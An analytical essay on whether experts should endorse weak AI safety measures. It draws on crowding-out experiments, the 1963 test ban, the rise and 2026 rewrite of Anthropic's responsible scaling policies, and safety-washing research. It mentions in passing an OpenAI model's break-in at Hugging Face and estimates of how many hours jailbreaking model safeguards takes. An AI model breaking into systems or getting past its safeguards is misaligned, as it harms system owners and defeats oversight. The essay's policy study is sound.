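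In a further experiment with 608 officials, support for regulation fell most when every company joined. It fell by 13 or 14 points with full participation, 8 points when 95% of companies joined, 4 to 6 points at 75%, and no more than 4 points at 50% or 55%. Malhotra (2019), summarising the work for Stanford's business school, suggested that a promise by the whole industry may look like a true substitute for a law. If only half the industry makes the promise, the remaining companies can plainly carry on as before.

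In the simulated political contests that the same summary describes, supporters of regulation won 68% of the time when the industry made no promise. That fell to 4% when the whole industry made a demanding promise and 16% when it made a modest one. So a modest promise had most of the effect of a demanding one, provided that everyone joined. Nobody has observed real laws failing at these rates, though.

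There are some reasons to discount the results. The researchers asked people to assume that companies would keep their word, and voters who distrust AI companies might react quite differently to a real promise. Participants also considered the half-industry and whole-industry versions one after the other, which probably exaggerated the gap between them. Audubon affiliates who started with the half-industry promise lowered their support by 3 to 6 points, but those who had already considered the whole-industry promise barely lowered it. Few officials replied, about 9% of those invited to the first survey and 6% of those invited to the second.

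The participants may also not have been making a mistake. If wind power companies cut bird deaths by 60%, a ban on turbines near birds would save fewer birds, so it is reasonable to want the ban less. It is more worrying that a modest promise did nearly as well with the public as a demanding one. If people were only adjusting to the remaining harm, they should have cared more about how much the companies had promised to do.

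### When a promise increases support for a law

By contrast, two studies in Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) suggest that public support for legislation can increase after companies announce changes of their own, perhaps because an announcement prompts people to see the issue as one that needs regulating. Their examples of such changes include sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Dana and Nadler also considered the possibility that people would instead think companies had the problem in hand. The effect on support depended on people's political orientation.

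The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice the companies had adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what the companies had promised. If a supermarket chain switches to cage-free eggs, it shows that the switch is affordable, which is an argument for making its competitors switch too but a weak argument for banning egg farming.

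If the same holds for AI, the September 2026 accord's promise of external auditors may make mandatory audits seem more reasonable but a licensing system or a halt seem less necessary. In that case, a researcher who wants mandatory audits has less to fear from endorsing the accord than one who wants a halt.

Whether a promise delays regulation also depends on whether anyone was going to regulate. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models this mathematically as a game between companies that can restrain themselves, activists who can boycott them, and a government regulator. Each player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do later.

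When no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott. Activists gain, because they get a change that no government would have given them, and companies lose. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to forestall a law, and in that case companies gain and activists lose. Self-regulation saves the government the cost of administering rules, but it also delays government action. A regulator who hopes that a company will fix the problem has a reason to wait, and the company has a reason to encourage that hope.

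The model is theoretical rather than empirical, but it suggests asking of any company promise how close legislators were to acting when it was made. This includes responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies say what safeguards they will require before building more dangerous models. A promise is probably a gain if legislators had no plans to act, but if they were close to passing a law, it may be mainly a way to stop them, and an expert who praises it would be helping to block the law.

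### A cheap policy next to a costly one

Researchers have also found crowding out between two government policies. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in experiments published in 2019, which Raimi (2021) reviews in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*. The two policies were a costly carbon tax of $40 a ton and a cheap *nudge*, meaning a measure that steers people without limiting their choices. Under the nudge, electricity companies would put households on a green energy plan unless they opted out.

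Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70% chose the tax when the only alternative was to do nothing. When the nudge was also available, 55% chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge. Participants did not have to give up one policy to get the other.

Two repetitions with a larger sample found smaller drops of about 8 points, which could have been due to chance. But a later experiment found a drop in support from 45% to 26%, and it also ruled out the possibility that people just dislike adopting two policies at once. When the researchers offered some participants a nudge that enrolled workers in pension plans, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%. So the cheap policy reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem.

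Policy expertise did little to prevent this effect. The researchers surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. The tax was supported by 76% of those who considered it first, but only 59% of those who considered the nudge first. In most of the experiments, participants also rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

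The last experiment tested ways to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. Support was 72% among participants who considered the nudge first but also learned that it would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. In another group, which learned that the government could use the tax revenue to reduce other taxes, 73% supported the tax. Neither message reduced support for the nudge, which stayed at around 80%.

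This is encouraging for researchers who want to give conditional support, because it suggests that an expert can say "this law is a small step and leaves most of the danger in place" without turning people against the law, and that saying so may protect support for a stronger one. The evidence is limited, however, because the 10-point drop that the messages removed was only marginally significant. Participants also received the correction just before choosing, whereas a voter who sees an expert's name in a headline may never read what the expert said about the law's gaps.

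Raimi found the same pattern with geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to limit the effects of warming. When people hear about it, their support for cutting emissions may fall, but telling them that it cannot solve climate change alone reduces or removes that effect. Raimi also concludes that crowding-out effects are often small and that campaigners can avoid them.

Two of her other recommendations could apply to AI. One is to make the weak measure resemble the strong one. People who take one environmentally friendly action are more likely to take a second if the two are very similar. By contrast, encouraging college students to recycle plastic reduced their support for a campus nature reserve fund. The other recommendation is to present the weak measure as part of a larger goal. Appeals to save energy for the environment's sake can raise support for environmental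 policy, while appeals to save money can lower it. A sponsor who promotes an AI disclosure law as good for business might therefore do more harm to later bills than one who presents it as a start on controlling dangerous systems. However, most of this research compares one personal habit with another and provides little direct evidence about pairs of laws.

### Small requests and larger ones

People who hope for the stepping-stone effect often rely on an old finding in psychology about the *foot-in-the-door* technique, which is asking for a small favour before a larger one. People who agree to the small favour are supposed to be more likely to agree to the larger one, perhaps because they now think of themselves as helpful. Similarly, a legislator who voted for a disclosure law might come to see herself as someone who supports AI safety.

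Beaman and four co-authors combined fifteen years of this research in a 1983 meta-analysis. Dickens, whose essay relies on it, describes the evidence as mixed and sometimes pointing in the wrong direction.

A year later, another meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 between making the small request first and getting agreement to the larger one, an effect they called small even under the best conditions. If half of all the people asked would agree, that correlation means about 58% agreement among those who got the small request first and 42% among the rest. The technique worked only for causes that benefit others. The time between the two requests made no difference, which gives some support to the hope that a law passed this year will help a bill in three years' time.

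They also examined the reverse technique, *door-in-the-face*, in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then makes a smaller one. The correlation was about the same, 0.15, but the technique worked only if the second request came soon after the first. Campaigners who demand a halt and then settle for audits are doing something similar. The radical flank effect, in which a movement's more demanding wing changes support for its moderates, differs because it involves two groups.

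A more recent review, *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson, 2024), also covers the opposite possibility, *moral licensing*, in which people who have done something good feel free to do something bad. It pooled 217 results from more than 31,000 participants. A good deed reliably led to more good behaviour in foot-in-the-door studies with requests that benefit others (a moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations), and to licensing in studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards (a smaller effect of 0.25). Outside those conditions, it did not reliably change what people did next.

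Together, these reviews give modest support to the idea that a person who agrees to a small request will later agree to a bigger one. A legislature differs from a single person because many of its members will have changed by the time the stronger bill arrives, and lobbyists will be trying to influence all of them. The companies that accepted a disclosure law may fight hard against binding standards.

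### The nuclear test ban of 1963

Historical cases can show effects that take decades, which surveys cannot. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The three governments had been negotiating a ban on all tests since 1958, but could not agree on inspections, which the Americans thought necessary for telling underground tests from earthquakes. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

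There is a good case that the partial ban reduced the pressure for a full one. Much public opposition to testing came from fear of radioactive fallout, which had turned up in milk and in children's teeth, and underground tests produced far less of it. Campaigning against nuclear weapons declined in the United States after 1963, while both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The American military chiefs also made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, so to win the partial ban the government had to commit to tests that a full ban would have ended.

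President Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step", and its preamble commits the parties to seek an end to all tests. Statements like these removed crowding out in the carbon tax experiments, but they did not keep the public engaged for long after 1963. The treaty was not the only cause of the decline in engagement, since the Vietnam War was also drawing activists away by the middle of the decade.

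The case for accepting the partial treaty is that a full ban may have been out of reach. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered two or three. Even if negotiators had split the difference, the US Senate might well have rejected the result. Refusing the partial treaty would then have meant more fallout and no ban at all. The treaty also prepared some later steps. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeated its aim of ending all tests, and a 1974 agreement limited the size of underground ones. In 1991 a group of countries tried to use the partial treaty's amendment procedure to turn it into a full ban, but the United States and Britain opposed them.

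The treaty probably weakened public demand for a full ban, but it is much less clear that it delayed one, because governments were not close to agreeing on inspections. People who cite historical cases as evidence that weak measures crowd out stronger ones often address only the effect on public demand, not whether the stronger measure was delayed.

The role of fallout suggests which AI measures are most likely to reduce public concern. A law that deals with harms people notice, such as chatbots that hurt children, could calm voters without addressing loss of control, though it may still be well worth passing. Incident reporting should raise public concern, because it publicizes events that companies might otherwise keep quiet.

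### How far this applies to AI laws

Dickens looked for evidence on whether weak regulations lead to strong ones and found it inconclusive. He could think of examples in which strong rules followed weak ones and examples in which they did not. Even where strong rules followed, growing public concern might have caused both the weak rules and the strong ones. He still concludes that weak AI regulations are good and strong ones much better. His main worry is that people who campaign for weak rules could be campaigning for strong ones instead. But he thinks a group that wants a halt loses little by issuing a statement in favour of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither competed with a stronger bill.

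That reasoning fitted the state laws when he wrote in June 2026. It fits Congress less well now, because the three federal proposals from December do compete for the same committee time. A researcher who endorses the weakest of them could help it displace the strongest.

AI laws might crowd out support for stronger regulation more than the voluntary promises in the experiments did. Promises crowd out the most support when the whole industry joins, and a law binds everyone it covers from the start. To a voter, a disclosure law could look much like a modest promise by every company, and promises of that kind reduced activists' support for regulation by 10 to 16 points. But a law can also create an agency and a flow of reports, which a promise usually doesn't. Surveys can't detect those benefits because they measure opinion within minutes, while a new agency needs years to become useful. Experiments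 are therefore much better at detecting crowding out than at detecting how weak laws lead to stronger ones, and their results probably make weak laws look worse than they are.

The two problems also differ. Companies that use 30% recycled plastic have solved part of the plastic problem, but it is harder to say what part of the loss-of-control problem a published safety plan solves, and most voters have no way to check. Voters could be easier to reassure about AI than about plastic, or harder if they distrust AI companies. Dickens adds that the public already supports strong AI regulation, and that politicians are the ones who need persuading. If he is right, the results for officials matter most, and they were roughly half to two-thirds the size of those for activists.

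So far, weak AI laws have not ended the demand for stronger ones. Illinois now requires the audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53, and members of Congress have proposed bills with much stronger powers. But the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face may have done more to prompt those bills than any state law did.

A fairly simple survey could test this directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and ask them all whether they support mandatory licensing for frontier models. The first group would be asked without any background, the second would first be told about the September accord or a disclosure law, and the third would also hear an expert explain what that measure fails to do. The survey should also ask about mandatory audits, to see whether support for audits rises while support for licensing falls.

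Until someone runs that test, researchers will have to rely partly on their own forecasts of AI progress. Crowding out can begin as soon as a law makes the news, while new agencies and supporters take years to have much effect. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years should therefore give less weight to the stepping-stone effect than someone who expects them in fifteen. But Salib's warning about waiting also applies to the person with the shorter forecast, because two years may be too little time to get a better bill.

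## What followed the endorsement of responsible scaling policies

Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) are the AI safety field's fullest test of what happens after experts endorse a weak measure. In 2023 several prominent safety researchers backed these voluntary company rules while saying that they were not enough. They hoped companies would promise to pause AI development under certain conditions and governments would later turn the promise into law. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first RSP, dropped its promise to pause. This is only one case, and people disagree about what to learn from it.

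### How an RSP works

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked out the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. An RSP of the original kind has four steps:

1. The company names a capability threshold, such as a model being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
2. It lists the safeguards that any model past the threshold must have.
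3. It tests its models often enough to notice when one is getting close.
4. If a model passes the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company pauses development or release until they are.

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with little expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. It requires filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company turned on these safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic didn't have to pause because the safeguards were ready.

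ASL-4 was going to be much harder to meet than ASL-3. Most people took it to require protection against state-backed hackers. The 2023 policy didn't specify the details, but Anthropic promised to settle them before it went beyond ASL-3.

The company could also loosen its limits by having its board change the policy or by invoking an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause's history. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, it applied if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

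### The dispute in 2023

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, gave the most careful endorsement. He thought very good responsible scaling policies could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold, and that Anthropic's early version already helped by making protective work urgent. He also said that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause, including on computer hardware, would cut the risk further.

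Christiano did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, because some companies would not adopt them and nobody would oversee them properly. He endorsed them largely because he expected them to make regulation more likely by showing officials what companies already did and giving legitimacy to the idea that AI might need serious precautions. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought RSPs would make regulation harder. He added that he was no expert on policy, and that he had mostly seen RSPs proposed where the likely alternative was to do less.

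Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, called RSPs "pauses done right". He complained that pause campaigners had not told governments what to enact or when the pause should end, and said an RSP specifies both. He also thought companies and governments would give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they might accept strict conditions on models that did not exist yet. He hoped governments would make RSPs compulsory, so that developers who could not show that a powerful model was safe would have to stop until the science caught up.

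Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause at once, but he doubted that a big coalition would support that. He thought people who saw the dangers as distant or small might still agree that certain test results would justify stopping, and he hoped such agreement would grow into a broad consensus on conditional pausing. He thought the risk that governments would treat responsible scaling policies as sufficient was fairly low, because company policies would become the minimum where the public wanted strict rules and would otherwise be a major improvement on nothing.

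Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, called RSPs risk management done wrong. Other dangerous industries start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs expected to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. RSPs based their thresholds on capabilities and gave no probabilities of harm, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a threshold was in the right place. Campos also thought the escape clause was "effectively killing commitments", since every AI company believes it is more responsible than its competitors. He wanted people to call the policies voluntary safety commitments, so that officials would not mistake them for a model of good regulation. He expected companies to promote weak versions of the policies that officials could not easily tell from strong ones.

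A critic also objected to the endorsement itself in a 2023 online dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, saying that an RSP tries to be both a forecast of what a company will do and a binding promise. Companies have good reason to promise little if they cannot later withdraw the promise. The critic feared that the policy would persuade people to "get off of Anthropic's back" and that Anthropic would then never supply the promised ASL-4 details.

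The other speaker, who defended RSPs with reservations, suggested withholding full endorsement until the ASL-4 standards existed. The critic replied that this might not work for long, because most people in AI safety already worked for the companies building advanced AI, and within a few years those who still withheld endorsement might have little influence left.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

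Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. The table, drawn mostly from Williams and Freund, shows the main changes.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a threshold before safeguards are ready | Anthropic pauses, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Security against government-backed thieves | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
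| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Safeguards for later models | Specified two levels ahead | Specified one level ahead |
| Safety goals | Part of the required levels | A public "roadmap" of non-binding goals |
| Public account of risk | Mainly reports on individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months, including some unreleased models |

Anthropic's main reason was competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a July revision, says that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this had not happened yet.

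Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more emphasis on flaws in the old design. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. But such pressure is a serious problem under any rule that has a company interpret tests whose results could harm it.

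He also thought Anthropic could not meet its next targets. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to secure models against governments by then without stopping development, possibly for years.

According to Karnofsky, the people who designed RSPs had imagined a threshold at which a company could stop before it imposed serious risk and still have enough evidence to persuade governments to act. The ASL-3 decision showed how large the gap between those two conditions can be. In May 2025 Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone". He expected a company that paused there to look alarmist and to help its competitors attract money and staff.

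Anthropic still makes a narrow promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic says it would then delay development and release as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. So the promise applies when a delay would least hurt Anthropic's competitive position. In a close race, where the pressure to skip precautions is greatest, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" a pause.

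Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to agree with much of it. They reasoned that if Anthropic kept its promise to pause and actually paused, it would fall behind. If it kept the promise but used the escape clause, it would have an incentive to play down the risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more information. They were also less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

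Their argument defends the rewrite well, but it does little to reassure people who endorsed the 2023 policy because of the pause.

### How the predictions turned out

Christiano predicted that RSPs would make protective work urgent, and for ASL-3 they did. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to *jailbreak* (trick into giving forbidden help). That work required many departments to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. Karnofsky is not a neutral source, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

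In the comments under the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that it had achieved much. He estimated that a determined person could get past the safeguards of almost any model in about ten hours. His example turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's filters did not cover at the time. One of the researchers behind that example said that getting past the biological filters had taken more like 40 hours, and that Anthropic had then fixed the flaw. The safeguards therefore seem to be a real obstacle, though perhaps a modest one for a well-organised group.

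The urgency did not last. According to Karnofsky, the ASL-4 goals were so daunting that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. An RSP seems to motivate a company when the target is difficult but achievable. This is a limitation for anyone mainly worried about loss of control, since the safeguards against it may be the hardest to achieve.

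The defender in the 2023 dialogue gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce tests and some specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years. The forecast applied only if no model reached ASL-3 in that time, and the company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, so nobody can score it. But the critic's worry was justified. Williams and Freund say that the ASL-4 standards "were never clearly defined" before version 3.0 removed them.

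Hubinger was right that other companies would follow. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Governments may deserve some of the credit, though, because sixteen companies promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

#### What legislators took from RSPs

The 2023 endorsers' most important forecast was that RSPs would lead to regulation. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the American laws mostly adopted the requirement to write, publish and follow a framework, and left out the commitment to pause. New York's original bill included the closest provision, a release ban, but the governor's rewrite removed it.

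The EU went further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs commits to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, which is recognisably a conditional pause. The developer first judges the risks by its own criteria, but the European Commission can now check the result.

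So the stepping-stone effect was only partial, because legislators mostly copied the easy part. Karnofsky thinks regulation generally works this way at present, because officials care a great deal about whether a practice would slow the industry down, and the best evidence that it won't is that companies already do it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, drew the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that if laws follow company practice, a company that stops making commitments also makes the matching laws less likely.

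A legal duty for companies to follow their own frameworks is also only as strict as those frameworks, which the companies can rewrite. Anthropic now meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance document, but it writes that document too.

Some Anthropic staff accept that RSPs did not lead to the regulation they had hoped for. Hubinger now says that people should put less weight on the original case for RSPs, because it depended on regulation that he considers extremely unlikely. His colleague Drake Thomas, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that the early commitments were meant to help write if-then rules into law and "ultimately failed at doing so". He blamed the political climate, limited uptake by other companies and the difficulty of setting precise thresholds years ahead. Thomas still saw some success, because a voluntary trial had exposed a bad design before it became law. That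 is a fair argument for voluntary measures, as long as there is time to try something else afterwards.

#### The pause that never came

Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%, according to Mowshowitz.

Hubinger's own argument helps to explain why. He had said that companies would accept strict conditions because any sacrifice would come later. That made the promise easy to obtain, but it also made a company's agreement weak evidence of what it would do when it had to make the sacrifice. An expert deciding whether to endorse such a promise should probably give more weight to what the company has to do this year.

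The endorsers also supported different things under one name. Karnofsky says a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he always expected any real restraint to come through policy. Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. He now says he was describing the text as written, not promising that it would stay the same. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise. There is a separate dispute about whether its staff and supporters were candid enough about this.

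Campos's criticism of the escape clause held up well. Anthropic never formally used the clause, but it dropped its commitment to pause for much the same reason stated there, that less careful competitors might go ahead. The grey zone also supports his complaint that the thresholds were not tied to a level of risk, though quantifying the risk would have been just as hard with so little evidence.

One of his warnings remains untested. Several forecasters and researchers he asked put the annual risk of extinction from an ASL-3 system above 1%, and as high as 5%. The absence of a catastrophe since May 2025 is almost no evidence for or against estimates of that size.

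Karnofsky hoped for a consensus on conditional pausing, but it did not form. He writes that some of the founding hopes of the RSP project "look untenable now", although he doesn't consider the matter completely settled.

### The argument over the larger lesson

The comments under Karnofsky's post soon turned to whether the field had made a strategic mistake. According to Habryka, safety researchers could have told policymakers about three years earlier that AI was already advancing too fast and asked for rules to slow it immediately. The alternative was to ask for conditional commitments, which sceptics might accept because they would take effect only once a model became dangerous. Most of the field's effort went into these commitments and the tests they needed. Habryka concluded that "If-then commitments are dead" and urged people to switch to the first approach.

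Another commenter, who had previously disagreed with Habryka about RSPs, conceded that Habryka's perspective had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about why. But the commenter rejected significant parts of Habryka's argument, so the concession about RSPs did not extend to everything Habryka thought people should have done instead.

How much harm the endorsement did depends partly on how many people it diverted from other work, and nobody who debated this had good figures. Habryka guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone to plans of this type. Karnofsky replied that most people in AI safety work on neither RSPs nor model tests, and that testing was popular before RSPs existed and has other uses. Someone who hires for METR said that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. A critic then listed 14 staff with a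 history in the wider field, and the METR commenter admitted overstating an earlier version of the claim.

Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. He agreed that there had been much less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped, but he saw this as "an even bigger update away from 'pause now' movements". If governments would not adopt restrictions that applied only to future, demonstrably dangerous models, they would presumably have been even less willing to stop development immediately. He also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point implied by the original RSP, because the earlier pause would have kept researchers from learning from more capable models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk.

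Habryka answered that he had in mind rules that would take effect immediately and slow development gradually, such as making developers liable for harm or banning new data centres, rather than a sudden pause in 2023. He thought these proposals had made more progress than conditional rules. SB 1047 had included liability, and members of Congress were calling for a moratorium on data centres, while nobody had worked out how to make a capability test trigger a law.

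Habryka's examples are not as strong as he suggests. SB 1047 never became law, and its safety plan was much like an RSP. He also says that many of the data centre proposals grew out of environmental worries that he considers confused. But Karnofsky was describing the politics of February 2026, which changed quickly. The bills before Congress in December are not law, but they make it hard to say now that there is "roughly no" appetite for slowing AI down.

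Karnofsky's argument has a deeper weakness, which is that he treats political will as something experts observe and then adapt to. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that AI companies help create that will when their leaders tell the public whether a pause is possible and desirable. Researchers also help create it, on a smaller scale. If most of them ask only for conditional commitments, a legislator may reasonably conclude that experts see no need for more. Karnofsky could reply that a few dozen researchers could not have moved Congress in 2023 whatever they asked for, and the record is consistent with both accounts.

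### What would have happened without the endorsements

Anthropic published its RSP before Christiano, Hubinger and Karnofsky publicly defended it, so their posts did not create the policy. The posts could have affected how widely it spread, how many people went to work on it and what officials thought of it. Almost all the evidence is about the effects of RSPs themselves, and the effect of endorsing them could be much smaller.

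It is also unclear what the laws would have looked like without RSPs. California might have passed nothing, because legislators would have had no existing practice to point to, or something stricter, because companies could not have offered their own frameworks as a standard. The EU would probably have regulated the most advanced models in some way regardless, since the European Commission proposed compulsory risk management for high-risk AI systems in 2021, two years before the first RSP. RSPs may still have supplied much of the detail in the EU's rules.

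The frameworks could also have crowded out stronger legislation. By 2026 most leading AI developers had one, and in the experiments on company promises the effect was largest when a whole industry took part. Interviews with the legislators and staff who worked on SB 1047 and SB 53 could show whether the frameworks made them less willing to demand more, although people are not very reliable at explaining why they did not do something.

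This uncertainty makes conditional support difficult in practice. Christiano said he would have had significant reservations if RSPs made regulation harder, but he could never observe that directly, because it would require a comparison with a world without RSPs. The defender in the 2023 dialogue proposed withholding full endorsement until Anthropic published its ASL-4 standards, a condition anyone could check. Someone who followed that advice would still have been waiting when Anthropic abandoned the standards in February 2026.

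## Safety-washing and what an expert's name lends

Siméon Campos feared that AI companies would pass off weak RSPs as strong ones, which is a form of safety-washing. Safety-washing can work partly because a company can point to respected people who work for it or speak well of it. An expert considering an endorsement therefore needs some idea of how much their name adds to a claim of safety, and of what happens when experts publicly withdraw their support.

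### From hotel towels to AI

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined *greenwashing* in 1986, after seeing cards in hotel rooms that asked guests to reuse their towels to help the environment. He concluded that the hotels mainly wanted smaller laundry bills. Animal welfare campaigners later spoke of *humanewashing* when companies sold meat from industrial farms in packages with pictures of rustic farms. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post from early 2023 at the latest, cites a food marketing firm's survey in which claims about animal welfare or naturalness made over half of consumers more inclined to buy a product.

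By the late 2010s, critics were accusing technology companies of *ethics-washing*, which means publishing principles or appointing an ethics board to keep regulators away. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made that charge in 2019 about an EU expert group he had served on. Some people in AI ethics remember hearing the term "safety-washing" as early as 2018, but it caught on among researchers who worry about AI catastrophe only after a forum contributor proposed it in 2022. The contributor's example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them.

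Chevron's preserve presumably helped some butterflies, and reusing towels saves water. But the charge of washing is that people come to believe a measure does much more good than it does, so a company cannot answer it just by showing that its measure does some good.

*Beware safety-washing* describes how an AI company might appear more committed to safety than it is. It could choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or set up a safety team, feature it in the media and give it little power. The post lists four harms: people lose track of what matters, they work for or fund companies they would otherwise avoid, they feel safer than they are, and companies lose their incentive to reduce the danger. An endorser can contribute to the last without saying anything false. If a company can get a reputation for safety from an expert's compliment, it has less reason to earn one by improving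 its safeguards.

The charge of safety-washing also depends on what the critic means by safety. *Beware safety-washing* warns that companies may say "safety" when they mean unbiased and inoffensive models, which would distract from catastrophic risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has nearly the opposite complaint. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic's policies always concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm its chatbot could already do. She also says that in 2026 the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. Khlaaf could therefore consider it safety-washing when a researcher endorses a policy for how it handles loss of control, even if the policy did everything the researcher hoped.

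### Whether washing requires intent

A company that advertises safety work it knows to be worthless is safety-washing by any definition. Researchers disagree about whether the term also applies to people who sincerely believe in their work. Several argued about this online after a critic questioned whether some papers from an Anthropic fellowship were really safety research.

The papers' defenders took "safety-washing" as an attack on the researchers' motives. One defender, who knew several of the supervisors and was confident they cared about safety, thought an honest mistake was the simplest explanation if the papers were bad. The defender added that if people at Anthropic were safety-washing on purpose, at least one person there who sincerely cared about safety would probably have quit and said so.

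The other side replied that nobody had alleged a conscious plot. Statisticians who worked for tobacco companies probably thought they were honest too. When billions of dollars are at stake, researchers' errors can come to favour their employer without anyone intending it. This side also thought that silence proved little, because some former Anthropic staff had signed agreements not to criticise the company (which Anthropic says it won't enforce), and very few insiders had spoken up about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed.

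Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it of "gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so his resignation is weak evidence about the motives of Anthropic's safety researchers.

For an expert deciding on an endorsement, the second view is more useful. A voter who wrongly believes that a company has its models under control is no better off if the company believes it too. Intent does matter for what the expert should do next, because sincere people may change their work when shown the problem, and they are more likely to listen if the critic hasn't started by calling them frauds. Motives are also very hard to prove from outside. An expert who refuses because "this policy contains no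 test for loss of control" gives a reason that anyone can check by reading the policy, and avoids the argument about motives that would follow from calling it a sham.

### When a safety test measures capability

Richard Ren, Steven Basart, Adam Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a way to measure one kind of washing without judging anyone's motives. They wanted to know whether benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) that researchers present as measures of safety mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company can train a bigger model, watch the "safety" score go up and announce progress on safety. The method has four steps:

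1. Collect the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. Combine these into one capability score for each model, using the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It captured roughly three quarters.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark.
4. Rank the models by both scores and calculate the correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

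The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was much weaker for tests of jailbreak resistance. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models knew more and so were more dangerous.

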